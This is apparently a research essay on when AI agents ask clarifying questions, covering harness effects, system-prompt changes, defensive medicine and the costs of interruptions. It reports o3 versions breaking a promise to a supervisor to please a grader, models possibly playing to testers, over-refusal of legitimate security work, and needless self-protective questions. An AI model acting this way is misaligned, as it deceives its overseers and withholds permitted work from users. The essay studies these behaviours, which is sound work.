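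The ambiguous version is a better test because it gave the agent some reason for doubt. Its instructions were to avoid clearly secret material and decide whether the profile was needed, but the tool's description made the profile sound like a normal part of submitting the work. Yet across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents broke a rule in more than half of runs and seldom asked. Changing the harness helped only some models. In NullClaw, the two DeepSeek models and GLM-5.3 asked in 19–29% of these runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna never asked.

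### The same instructions in Codex and Claude Code

*AM-BENCH* compares whole harnesses, so it can't show which part of a harness caused a difference in results. Trinh and colleagues varied the instructions and the tools for asking on tasks from HiL-Bench. Their tests included GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, both of which come with a tool for asking the user. With the default settings, the agents rarely used it. In some cases the harness strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent moved from planning to doing the work. Such an agent would seem very reluctant to ask, whatever its threshold for asking.

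The researchers then added a written guide on when and how to ask, and reinforced it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. They also gave the agents a second tool for asking, which the agents used much more effectively than the built-in one. Trinh and colleagues had expected this because they thought a new tool would avoid any restrictions that training and default instructions had placed on the built-in one.

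With these additions, pass@3 rose from 7% to 53% in Codex but only from 3% to 15% in Claude Code. Codex also went from asking 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, while Claude Code asked only 0.9 more.

Codex and Claude Code also responded to different wordings. Codex responded strongly to an order that it "MUST ask" and a warning that it would otherwise fail the task. Claude Code responded more to a ban on inference. The original guide had let an agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the existing code, and the new wording ruled out even answers that the code implied. This improved Claude Code's pass@3 by 22%, which must be a relative increase because its best result was only 15%. The ban didn't improve Codex's results further. With both the order to ask and the ban, Claude Code reached 12%.

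The two wordings probably affect different parts of the decision. An agent that stays silent because it expects to work out the answer needs a reason to distrust its inference, and the ban forbids it to rely on that inference. An agent that doesn't expect to work out the answer but sees little point in asking may respond to a warning about failure. Trinh and colleagues say the ban had no effect on Codex because Codex was already asking about as much as it could. That is hard to reconcile with the ninefold increase in its questions when it was ordered to ask, unless the comparisons started from different instructions.

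Every gap in HiL-Bench requires the agent to ask a question, so a rule against inferring missing information can do little harm there. In an office, an agent following the same rule might see that last year's report used fiscal quarters and still interrupt the user to ask which kind of quarter to use.

Because each company's harness ran that company's own model, these results can't show whether the resistance to the instruction to ask came from Claude Opus 4.7 or from Claude Code. GPT-5.5, however, was tested in two harnesses. In SWE-agent, the harness used in the original HiL-Bench study, it asked early. In Codex, it spent more time exploring first, even with the added instructions, though with them it asked more overall. It solved 29% of the tasks in SWE-agent, 7% in Codex by default, and 53% in Codex with the added instructions. The comparison is rough because the instructions differed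 as well as the software. Even so, GPT-5.5's 46-point range is wider than the 40-point gap between it and the leader of the HiL-Bench leaderboard in December.

### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Most users of an AI model never see the instructions it receives. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, notes that Anthropic is the only major developer to publish the system prompts of its chat apps. He compared the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April 2026) and found that the later one had a new section on whether to act or ask for clarification.

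According to that section, when a request leaves out minor details, people usually want Claude "to make a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask at the start only if it can't answer without the missing information, for example because the user forgot to attach a file. If a tool such as a search or a calendar might answer its question, Claude should try the tool before asking the user. Once it starts a task, it should continue until the answer is complete.

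If a user asked a Claude app with these instructions for last quarter's sales, Claude would probably give a figure, perhaps after searching for earlier reports. Under the section, Claude had to judge for itself whether the meaning of "quarter" was a minor detail. The section also set a stricter condition for asking than genuine ambiguity, the condition mentioned in Anthropic's constitution. A business that ran the same model in its own harness would still get the effects of training on the constitution, but not the April instructions.

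Anthropic later removed the section. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) gives three dated versions of the prompt, and those of 30 October and 9 November lack it. The November version still instructs Claude to try to address even an ambiguous request before asking, and to ask no more than one question per reply. A similar line was already there in April. Another passage instructs Claude to use its search tool instead of asking when a user mentions something like "my team" without explanation.

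One addition makes Claude more ready to ask. If a user wants to know the dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child and gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude should ask for both. The reason given in the prompt is that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. This fits the threshold model because that risk outweighs the few seconds a question takes.

Newer models have similar instructions. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from September, and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from November, both include the line about addressing an ambiguous request first, though the September prompt has no section on acting versus clarifying.

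Anthropic doesn't explain the removal. The section disappeared from the prompt of a model that was already in use, so it fits poorly with Willison's suggestion that Anthropic dropped another rule, about describing actions between asterisks, because the new model no longer needed it. Anthropic may have wanted a shorter prompt, or may have put the guidance somewhere else. Willison points out in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that the published prompts omit tool descriptions and instructions for particular features, and don't cover Claude Code. One of Claude's tools is called "ask_user_input_v0", and its description could easily include advice on when to use it.

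The wording alone can't show how much the section affected Claude. Pu and colleagues cut an earlier Claude model's questions by more than half by changing a note about the user, so a large effect is possible. Measuring it would require sending the same underspecified requests to Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the section. Comparing the April and November versions of the app would be less reliable, because Anthropic changed many other instructions in between.

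### What a model's propensity can mean

If the section did affect Claude, measurements of how often Claude Opus 4.7 asks questions in the app could have differed between April and November, even though the model was the same. It is therefore not obvious what it means for a model to have a propensity to ask.

One could define a model's readiness to ask as its average ask rate over a set of harnesses, but the result depends on the set. In *AM-BENCH*, DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest average of the five models and GPT-5.6 Sol comes fourth. Without NullClaw, GPT-5.6 Sol comes first, with 14.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fourth, with 8.4%. The share of variation due to models also depends on the set. If everyone used the same harness, every difference in ask rates on the same tasks would come from the models or from chance. As harnesses became more varied, the models' share would fall, even if the models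 didn't change. The share due to doctors likewise depends on how varied their surroundings are, so Molitor's 60–80% applies to cardiologists moving between American regions and isn't a general estimate of how much surroundings matter.

Under a stricter definition, one model would be more ready to ask than another only if it asked more in every harness. Only three of the ten pairs among the five models keep the same order in all four harnesses, and GPT-5.6 Luna asks less in each of those three. In two of them, the gap shrinks to half a point or less in one harness, which could easily be chance. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash asked clearly more than GPT-5.6 Luna in all four harnesses.

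Few general claims that one model asks more than another would pass such a test. A more accurate description of a model would list its ask rates, each for a particular harness, set of instructions and type of gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, had an ask rate of 47% in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw. That difference depends partly on the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol's ask rate rose with the same change of harness. Training can therefore matter even where the harness seems to decide how often an agent asks, because it shapes how the model responds to the harness.

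A company that uses a single harness only needs to know how often a model asks in that harness, but it has as much reason to measure again after changing the harness as after changing the model. A developer whose customers use many harnesses has a harder job, because a model that asks sensibly in the developer's own tests might ask in half of its runs for one customer and almost never for another.

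## Questions asked for self-protection

An agent that asks in half of its runs may be asking more than its user needs, possibly to protect itself. Doctors sometimes order a test mainly to protect themselves against a complaint or a lawsuit, a practice known as defensive medicine. Its active form is adding tests or referrals that the patient doesn't need, and its passive form is avoiding risky procedures or turning away patients who are likely to do badly. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* points out that weakening the threat of lawsuits could raise medical spending as well as lower it, because doctors might take on risky work they had been avoiding.

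### Patients who cannot sue

Motives are hard to observe, so economists look for cases where the legal threat to doctors changes while the patients stay much the same. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) examined all elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, when some American states were reforming their malpractice laws. Reforms that directly reduced the pressure on doctors, such as caps on damages, cut spending by 5–9% without substantially changing deaths or complications.

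Reforms that only indirectly limited liability had no substantial effect, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*. The direct reforms had a larger effect on patients with milder heart disease than on those who had had a heart attack. This fits the threshold model, since a small change in threshold affects only borderline cases, which are probably more common among the milder patients. The extra treatment that came from legal pressure cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

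*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares patients who can sue their doctors with patients who can't. Active-duty American service members can't sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue if a civilian hospital treats them. Their relatives can sue in both places. If, for example, care on base cost 8% less than care off base for service members and 3% less for relatives, the 3% would reflect how base hospitals work, and the remaining 5 percentage points would reflect the doctors' immunity. Frakes and Gruber also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and service members had to go to civilian ones.

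By both methods, spending was about 5% lower on hospital patients who couldn't sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) also reports that these patients had 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of worse health as a result. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, but Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". Service members are healthier than most patients. Military doctors are also more likely to be on a salary, so they may have less to gain from extra tests.

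These effects are real but modest. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that changes to liability law would reduce American health spending by only about 0.5%, according to *Study*, a round-up of press reports by KFF Health News. Legal pressure also seems to matter less where something else already restrains doctors. In *Medical Liability, Managed Care, and Defensive Medicine*, Kessler and McClellan (2000) found that for less severe heart disease, direct reforms achieved less in areas where many people belonged to managed care plans, which limit the treatment they pay for. Abaluck and colleagues found no consistent link between malpractice laws and doctors' thresholds for ordering CT scans.

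### What doctors say about their own tests

Doctors can behave defensively even where patients almost never sue. For *Defensive Testing in Dutch Family Practice* (Van Boven, Dijksterhuis and Lamberts, 1997), 16 family doctors recorded their reasons for every test they ordered over a year, in 8,897 episodes of care. They also noted whether they had departed from their usual good practice to prevent complaints or criticism. They described 18% of their test orders as slightly defensive and 9% as clearly defensive, although none faced a formal complaint that year.

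Defensive blood tests found much less:

| Doctor's description of the test | Blood test results | Share abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Not defensive | 6,982 | 14% |
| Slightly defensive | 2,590 | 4% |
| Clearly defensive | 1,410 | 2% |

Without the defensive tests, the doctors would have had 36% fewer blood results and missed about 12% of the abnormal ones. Most of the defensive tests were therefore unproductive, but some revealed a problem the doctor hadn't expected.

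Doctors called 68% of tests ordered to reassure a patient at least slightly defensive, compared with 11% of tests ordered to confirm a disease. Clearly defensive tests made up 2% to 14% of orders, depending on the doctor, though some of that range may reflect how willing each doctor was to admit the motive. The study covered only the active form of defensive medicine, so it can't show how often the same doctors avoided something a patient needed.

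Doctors also respond to what colleagues expect. In 2010, Frances Lee Lucas and colleagues published a survey of American cardiologists about cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Circulation*, a news report on the survey, 614 of the 994 cardiologists contacted replied. Some 27% said they had ordered the procedure because they felt pressure from their peers. In the regions with the lowest medical spending, 11.9% said they had ordered it for fear of a malpractice suit, compared with 35.1% in the regions with the highest. The share who said they had ordered it because a referring doctor expected it was also higher in the highest-spending regions, at 35.5% compared with 19.1% in the lowest.

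The survey shows that fear of malpractice suits is correlated with high spending, but not that the fear causes the spending. Heavy testing in a region might instead lead its cardiologists to see an omitted test as legally risky. Lucas also stressed in HealthDay's *Malpractice Fears Can Influence Medical Practice* (2010) that the researchers had not called the procedures unnecessary.

Doctors' answers about why they order tests depend heavily on the question. In *Defensive Medicine in an Emergency Department*, a survey about a blood test for heart damage, no doctor gave fear of malpractice as the main reason for ordering it, but 38.3% gave that reason when asked about patients without heart symptoms. Yet 36.2% said that doctors would order just as many of these tests without the fear of lawsuits. *Why clinicians overtest*, a review of 65 articles, found 34 that cited fear of litigation as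 a cause of unnecessary testing, but also several studies in which it was not considered a major cause.

### What an agent might protect

Training can give an AI model an incentive to protect itself, much as the threat of a lawsuit does for a person, by rewarding it for looking careful. Suppose an error is four times as bad for a user as being asked a question, so the model should ask when it is less than 75% sure. If graders penalized a wrong guess ten times as heavily as a needless question, training would push the model's threshold towards 90%. It would then also ask when it was between 75% and 90% sure, when users would be better off if it went ahead. A grader might even reward a question whose answer would not change what the model did.

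Asking can also shift some responsibility to the user. If the agent asks, "Shall I use fiscal quarters?" and the user agrees, the user shares the blame for a wrong report. Approval requests do this most directly, so a study of self-protection would need to count them separately.

For a model, the equivalent of turning away risky patients would be refusing legitimate work that looks dangerous. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), where "defensive" refers to defending computer systems, reports that models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system more secure and 34.3% of requests for help analysing malicious software. Telling a model that the user had authorisation may have made refusals more likely, perhaps because attackers often say the same thing. A model that reacts this way may be bad at telling defenders from attackers, in which case its refusals would only look self-protective.

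### A test for defensive questions

To avoid guessing at motives, researchers can call a question defensive if no plausible answer would change what the model does next, or if the model asks it more often when a grader seems to be watching.

They could check the first condition by copying a run at the moment the agent asks, giving each copy a different plausible answer, and comparing what the copies do next. "Fiscal or calendar quarters?" passes because the two answers lead to different tables. Asking whether the user wants fiscal quarters probably fails if the user has already written "use fiscal quarters", since the only plausible answer is yes. They would need several copies for each answer, because an agent can act differently from one run to the next on the same input.

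A question has no value of information if no answer would change what the agent does, though the agent may have asked it out of confusion rather than to protect itself. This test doesn't suit approval requests, which seek permission rather than information.

Some agents ask a question and then carry on without waiting for the answer, and Huang and colleagues count such runs as asking. Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude ask while it keeps working, so these questions aren't necessarily defensive. The agent's response to the answer is more informative. If the agent corrects its work when the user disagrees, the question was useful.

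The first condition would miss milder cases. Suppose an agent asks whenever it is less than 90% confident, instead of less than 75%. The answers to its extra questions would contradict its guess 10–25% of the time, so they would sometimes change what it does. The second condition could catch these cases. Suppose the agent asks in 30% of runs when nothing suggests a grader and in 45% when its files mention one. If the tasks, instructions and user are otherwise identical, the agent probably asks more because it believes someone is grading it. However, a capable model may recognise the mention of a grader as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want to see.

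### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI reduced that problem by changing what the model believed about graders instead of mentioning a grader in the instructions. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

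Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
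|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four saved versions, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The later models therefore probably hadn't just become more responsive to the documents in general.

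The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues did not measure how often the models asked for human input. If the same tendency affects questions, a model that believes graders reward checking with the user would ask too often, and one that believes they reward finished work would ask too rarely. In the promise experiment, the late version broke its promise in order to finish the job, although it could have stopped and reported the problem. A grader that rewards only finished work seems more likely to discourage questions than to encourage defensive ones.

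Researchers could settle this by adapting the method to teach one copy of a model that graders reward questions while users dislike interruptions, and another copy the opposite. If the first copy asked more questions than the second on the same tasks, the model would be asking to please graders, even when it believed users didn't want to be interrupted.

### Needless questions

Models do ask questions that don't help. In the April results from HiL-Bench, only 39–56% of the four leading models' questions targeted a real gap. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had nine models carry out 74 web tasks for simulated users, who described each task in their own words and often left something out. Of the models' 609 questions, 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and the rest matched no requirement.

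A question about a stated requirement could still be useful, because some of the simulated users described their requirements loosely. Others wanted to approve a draft before the agent sent anything. Asking for confirmation may therefore have helped these users, even though it looks like a way to get their agreement on record. The models also asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, with a limit of five per run, so if they were asking to protect themselves, they seldom did so.

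A needless question can make a model's work worse as well as slower. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its score fell from 58% to 47% on tasks such as bookings and messages where it already had the original instructions. The simulated users had replied with constraints that weren't part of the task.

In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, agents sometimes asked the user to choose a colour without listing the colours visible on the screen, leaving the user to look them up. The answer still determines what the agent buys, so the question isn't defensive under the first condition.

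None of this shows that models ask questions to shift blame. A model that was merely bad at judging what it needed to know would show the same poor precision and repeated confirmation. *OR-License* (2026), a test of agents on business planning problems, comes closest to naming the behaviour. Its instructions forbid a model playing a business contact from shifting responsibility or using clarification to avoid a clear question. The rule shows that the designers foresaw the problem, but not that any model has it.

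Asking a model for its reasons wouldn't help much either. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found little relation between agents' statements about responsibility for a joint decision and their behavior. Van Boven and colleagues could at least compare doctors' stated motives with the results of their tests.

### The pull towards silence

Self-protection could also keep a model from asking. A rater who sees only the next reply may take a question as a sign that the model can't do the job, and training on such judgements would teach the model to hide its doubts. Grading only the outcome adds to this pressure because it rewards correct guesses. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested agents that used websites with the help of images from the user's point of view, and reviewed 44 successful runs by two models, Terra and Gemini, on tasks that called for clarification. In 38 of them, the agent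 guessed, choosing an item while at least two readings of the request still pointed to different choices.

Other research also suggests that asking too little has been the more common fault. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a finding by Su and Cardie that models often recognise an ambiguity when asked about it, but otherwise answer directly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a study of ten models that asked too few clarifying questions, especially as conversations grew longer. Newer models can do better, though. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, added later to Sturgeon and colleagues' test of clarifying questions, scored 62–81%, far above most of the older models.

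A model might ask too many questions to look careful, or too few to look competent. Because these two motives could together explain any ask rate after the fact, the explanation is useful only if researchers first establish what the model's graders reward, or what the model believes they reward, and then predict whether it will ask more or less often.

### Separating self-protection from other causes

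A model that asks too much may be poor at detecting gaps, may underestimate its chance of being right, or may simply be following instructions. Each cause predicts a different response to a change in the experiment:

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result if this is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Poor detection | Tell the agent what is missing, or that nothing is | Needless questions mostly disappear |
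| Low confidence | Give it a reliable estimate of its chance of being right | It asks less where it had underestimated itself |
| Instructions | Remove the wording that encourages questions | It asks less on all kinds of task |
| Self-protection | Change what it believes graders reward | It asks less when it believes they reward finishing |

*AgentAbstain* is a good starting point because it pairs tasks on which an agent should ask with near-identical ones on which it should act. An agent that detects gaps poorly would ask about equally often on both. An agent that detects them well but sets too high a threshold for acting would ask more often on the first kind, but still too often on the second.

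The causes can also occur together. Suppose an agent asks 40 needless questions in 100 runs. The number falls to 25 when researchers tell it what is missing, and to 10 when they also give it a reliable estimate of its accuracy. Problems with detection and confidence then account for 30 of the 40 questions, though the split between them could depend on which change the researchers made first. The remaining 10 might come from instructions, self-protection, or a belief that errors harm users more than they really do. If the agent came to believe that its graders rewarded finishing, it would ask less if it had been protecting itself, but not if it was overestimating the harm to users.

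## Measuring where the threshold should be

Telling whether an agent overestimates the harm from its errors requires measuring that harm. The examples so far have assumed that a wrong report takes 20 minutes of the user's time and a question takes 5. A company setting a threshold for its own agents needs real figures for how much an answer helps and how much a question burdens the user. Researchers began collecting both kinds of data in 2026.

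### What an answer is worth

The most direct way to measure how much an answer helps is to run the same task with and without it. Gulati and colleagues did this with 84 underspecified tasks, supplying the missing information at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through, based on how many actions the same model took with complete instructions. Three or four models attempted each task three times under every condition, for more than 6,000 runs. Because the agents received the information without asking, the results don't depend on whether they noticed it was missing.

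The table shows how many percentage points the information added to pass@3, compared with never receiving it. "Input" means which data or files to use.

| Task and missing information | Pass@3 without it | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools, goal | 40% | +38 | +10 | +4 | −1 | −1 |
| Online tools, input | 33% | +13 | +3 | +3 | −1 | −8 |
| Code repair, goal | 46% | +40 | +35 | +21 | +35 | +25 |
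| Code repair, input | 63% | +37 | +29 | +16 | +16 | +12 |
| Code repair, constraint | 56% | +25 | +18 | +18 | +18 | +12 |
| Office work, goal | 12% | −1 | −4 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Office work, input | 19% | +4 | +2 | +6 | +2 | +2 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway. The table only partly supports this. The steep fall for goals appears only in the online-tool tasks, which are short (6–20 actions), so a wrong start wastes most of the run. In code repair, learning the goal near the end still added 25 points. The gradual decline for inputs is clear in code repair, but in the online-tool tasks most of the benefit was gone by the 30% mark. The online-tool and code-repair rows are each based on 18 to 31 task-model pairings, so one pairing can move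 a figure by 3 to 6 points.

If a failed task wastes an hour of the user's time, the gains in the first row mean that an answer saves, on average, about 23 minutes at the 10% mark, 6 minutes at 30% and just over 2 minutes at 50%. A question that takes 5 minutes is then well worth asking at 10%, barely worth asking at 30% and not worth asking at 50%. In code repair, the same question would be worth asking at any point. The right threshold therefore depends on how far the agent has got and how much of its work it would have to redo.

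In the 300 sessions of office work where these late-2025 models could ask freely, the ask rate was 52% for GPT-5.2, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. Gulati and colleagues consider this far too late for questions about the goal, but they base that judgement on results pooled across all three kinds of task. In office work, learning the goal made no measurable difference at any point, so there is no evidence that asking late did any harm.

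Models that asked more often weren't more successful either. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions, and Claude, which never asked more than one question, succeeded in 11%. The researchers suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than the number. Their examples don't fit this well, since GPT-5.2 asked specific questions, such as whether to use the fiscal or the calendar first quarter, while Claude's were broader. Claude may simply have been better at the tasks.

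### How often agents stop, and how long they wait

The burden a question places on users is harder to measure in a laboratory, where simulated users have nothing else to do. Records of real use are more informative. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%.

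An agent that asks when it is unsure should show this pattern, because complex tasks leave more room for doubt. But an agent that asked at random would also show it, because a longer task gives it more chances to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features of Claude Code, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the figures.

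Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get test results or other diagnostic information in 21%. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13% of cases, to get a password or other access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or correct it (32%). Some of those interruptions probably happened because Claude didn't ask a question it should have asked.

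Counting questions doesn't show how much trouble they cause. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, so many users were probably still at the screen and could answer at once. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026. A question that comes 40 minutes into a turn may go unanswered until the user returns.

Anthropic's staff now face this problem on a large scale. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The study also found that interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person, as Fortin (2026) notes in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*. The summary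 of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, instead describes the 80% as a share of delays, which would be a different quantity. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, understood the study to mean that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which fits Fortin's reading better.

Idle time is a poor measure of how much an agent's questions inconvenience people. Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes and waits for 48, and the user spends 3 minutes replying to it. If nobody needs the result until tomorrow, the questions take up only the user's 3 minutes, but if a customer is waiting on the phone, the 48 minutes matter far more. Some of the idle time may also come after the agent has finished and is waiting for its next job, and changing its threshold wouldn't shorten that wait. Hochstein points out that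 the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

The more serious burden is on people's attention. Fortin cites an Anthropic engineer who compared the work to looking after small children, who fuss as much about an unopened drink as about a cut finger. The user has to read each request to find out whether it matters. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. Fortin reports that this kind of work grew from 10% of the average employee's interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Part of that effort is due to agents' questions, but people would have to monitor their agents even if the agents never asked anything.

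### What answering does to the user's judgement

Asking a question can also change how carefully the user checks the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before making recommendations, while the others got recommendations straight away. Each person received one response that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. The researchers prepared the responses in advance, so mistakes were equally common in both groups.

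| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Responses with a mistake accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better, but they checked its work less. The effect was strongest for mistakes on a subject the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of those responses unchanged, compared with 43% when the mistake was about something else. A user who has just told an agent to use fiscal quarters may similarly be less likely to notice that it has their dates wrong.

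The questions may not be the only reason people accepted more responses. After asking, the assistant followed the preferences people had given, whereas the other group got one of two options at random, so some people may have accepted more because they liked the responses better. The participants also had little at stake, and two thirds of the responses contained a mistake, which is probably far more than in ordinary use.

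If the acceptance rates did carry over to real work, they would set a minimum standard for a useful question. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports are faulty when the agent doesn't ask. Users accept 39% of those, so about 8 faulty reports get through. If asking cuts the number of faulty reports to 10, users accept 52% of them and about 5 get through. But if asking only cuts it to 17, nearly 9 get through, more than without asking. A question would have to prevent at least a quarter of the faulty reports just to make up for the weaker checking.

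### One person, many agents

When one person supervises several agents, a question from one agent also delays the others. Suppose a user takes 5 minutes to answer a question while four other agents wait, and each minute that one of them waits is as bad for the user as losing 15 seconds of their own time. The user then loses the equivalent of 5 + 4 × 5 × ¼ = 10 minutes. If an error would lose them 20 minutes, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. With 12 other agents waiting, the user would lose 20 minutes to the question, as much as to an error, so the agent should never ask.

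*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In every period it can search for the information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait, and it can submit a question at any time. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. Unfinished tasks, searches, questions and answers all have costs, and the aim is to finish every task at the lowest total cost.

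One of their examples shows why agents can't set their priorities separately. Suppose three agents have run out of other work. One is preparing an urgent order, one a sales report and one a meeting invitation. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for the order, 1 for the report and 0.5 for the invitation. A single search has a 75% chance of finding the missing information for the order, a 10% chance for the report and no chance for the invitation. The penalty is 0.01 for each search and 0.10 for each question asked and answered. The person is always available.

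If only the order and the report are waiting, the person should answer the question about the order first, at an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. With the invitation also waiting, the person should start with the report:

- **Report first, while the order agent searches.** The first period costs 5.61, made up of 5.50 for the delay to all three tasks, 0.10 for the question and 0.01 for the search. There is a 75% chance that the search succeeds, leaving only the invitation, at a further cost of 0.60. Otherwise the order and the invitation both need answers, at a further cost of 5.20. The expected total is 5.61 + 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 5.20 = 7.36.
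- **Order first, while the report agent searches.** The first period again costs 5.61. The search succeeds only 10% of the time, and otherwise the report and the invitation both need answers, at a further cost of 2.20. The expected total is 5.61 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 2.20 = 7.65.

The invitation leaves the person with less time, so it is now better to let the order agent try to find its own answer, even though nothing about the order or the report has changed.

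In the model, asking is more attractive when the agent has other work to do, because it can ask early and carry on while it waits. It is also more attractive when the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question once it finds the answer. In one example, allowing withdrawal raised the person's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75%, yet lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses people's attention.

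They also propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and adds this delay to the cost of a question. In simulations, it reduced total costs by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, compared with the same method without the added delay. They then tried it with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which had to choose suppliers for four purchases. When searching was expensive and the person was seldom available, the agents asked 3.0 questions on average instead of 4.0, and costs fell by 11%. These results come from only ten sets of purchases, and the savings varied widely between them. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, the method made no difference.

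The model's agents never guess, so it leaves out the choice that has mattered most so far, which is whether to guess or ask. It also assumes that every answer is correct. It can therefore help decide whether an agent should search or ask, but not how sure the agent should be before it goes ahead. The lesson about delay applies to both decisions, and some companies already act on it. Wang and colleagues mention that when staff are short, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate.

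### What the records leave out

Even a company with complete records of its agents' work would lack some of the figures it needs. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks, asks for human input on 200, and proceeds without asking on the other 800. Users report mistakes in 16 of the 800, or 2%. If users notice only one mistake in five, the true error rate is 10%. For the 200 tasks where the agent asked, nobody knows whether its guess would have done harm.

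The company can recover part of this information. If the agent records its best guess before it reads each reply, the company can see how often the two differ. The company could also make the agent ask in a small random sample of the tasks where it would otherwise go ahead. If the agent asked in 200 such cases and the user contradicted its guess in 30, its estimated error rate on those tasks would be about 15%, give or take 5 points. The cases where the agent only narrowly decided whether to ask are the most useful for setting a threshold, just as marginal scans were for judging doctors. But not every wrong guess is harmful, so someone would still have to estimate what each mistake would have led to.

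Rare, irreversible harm is even harder to measure. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Claude, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and most irreversible actions do no harm. But if deleting the wrong file would take 5,000 minutes to fix and asking a question takes 5, the threshold is 99.9%. To be 95% confident that an agent is right that often, a company would need to see about 3,000 deletions in a row without a mistake. Few companies could collect that much evidence, and none would want to lose files to learn the error rate. People have to judge how bad the worst outcome of such actions would be, because a clean record so far is weak evidence that the agent is reliable enough.

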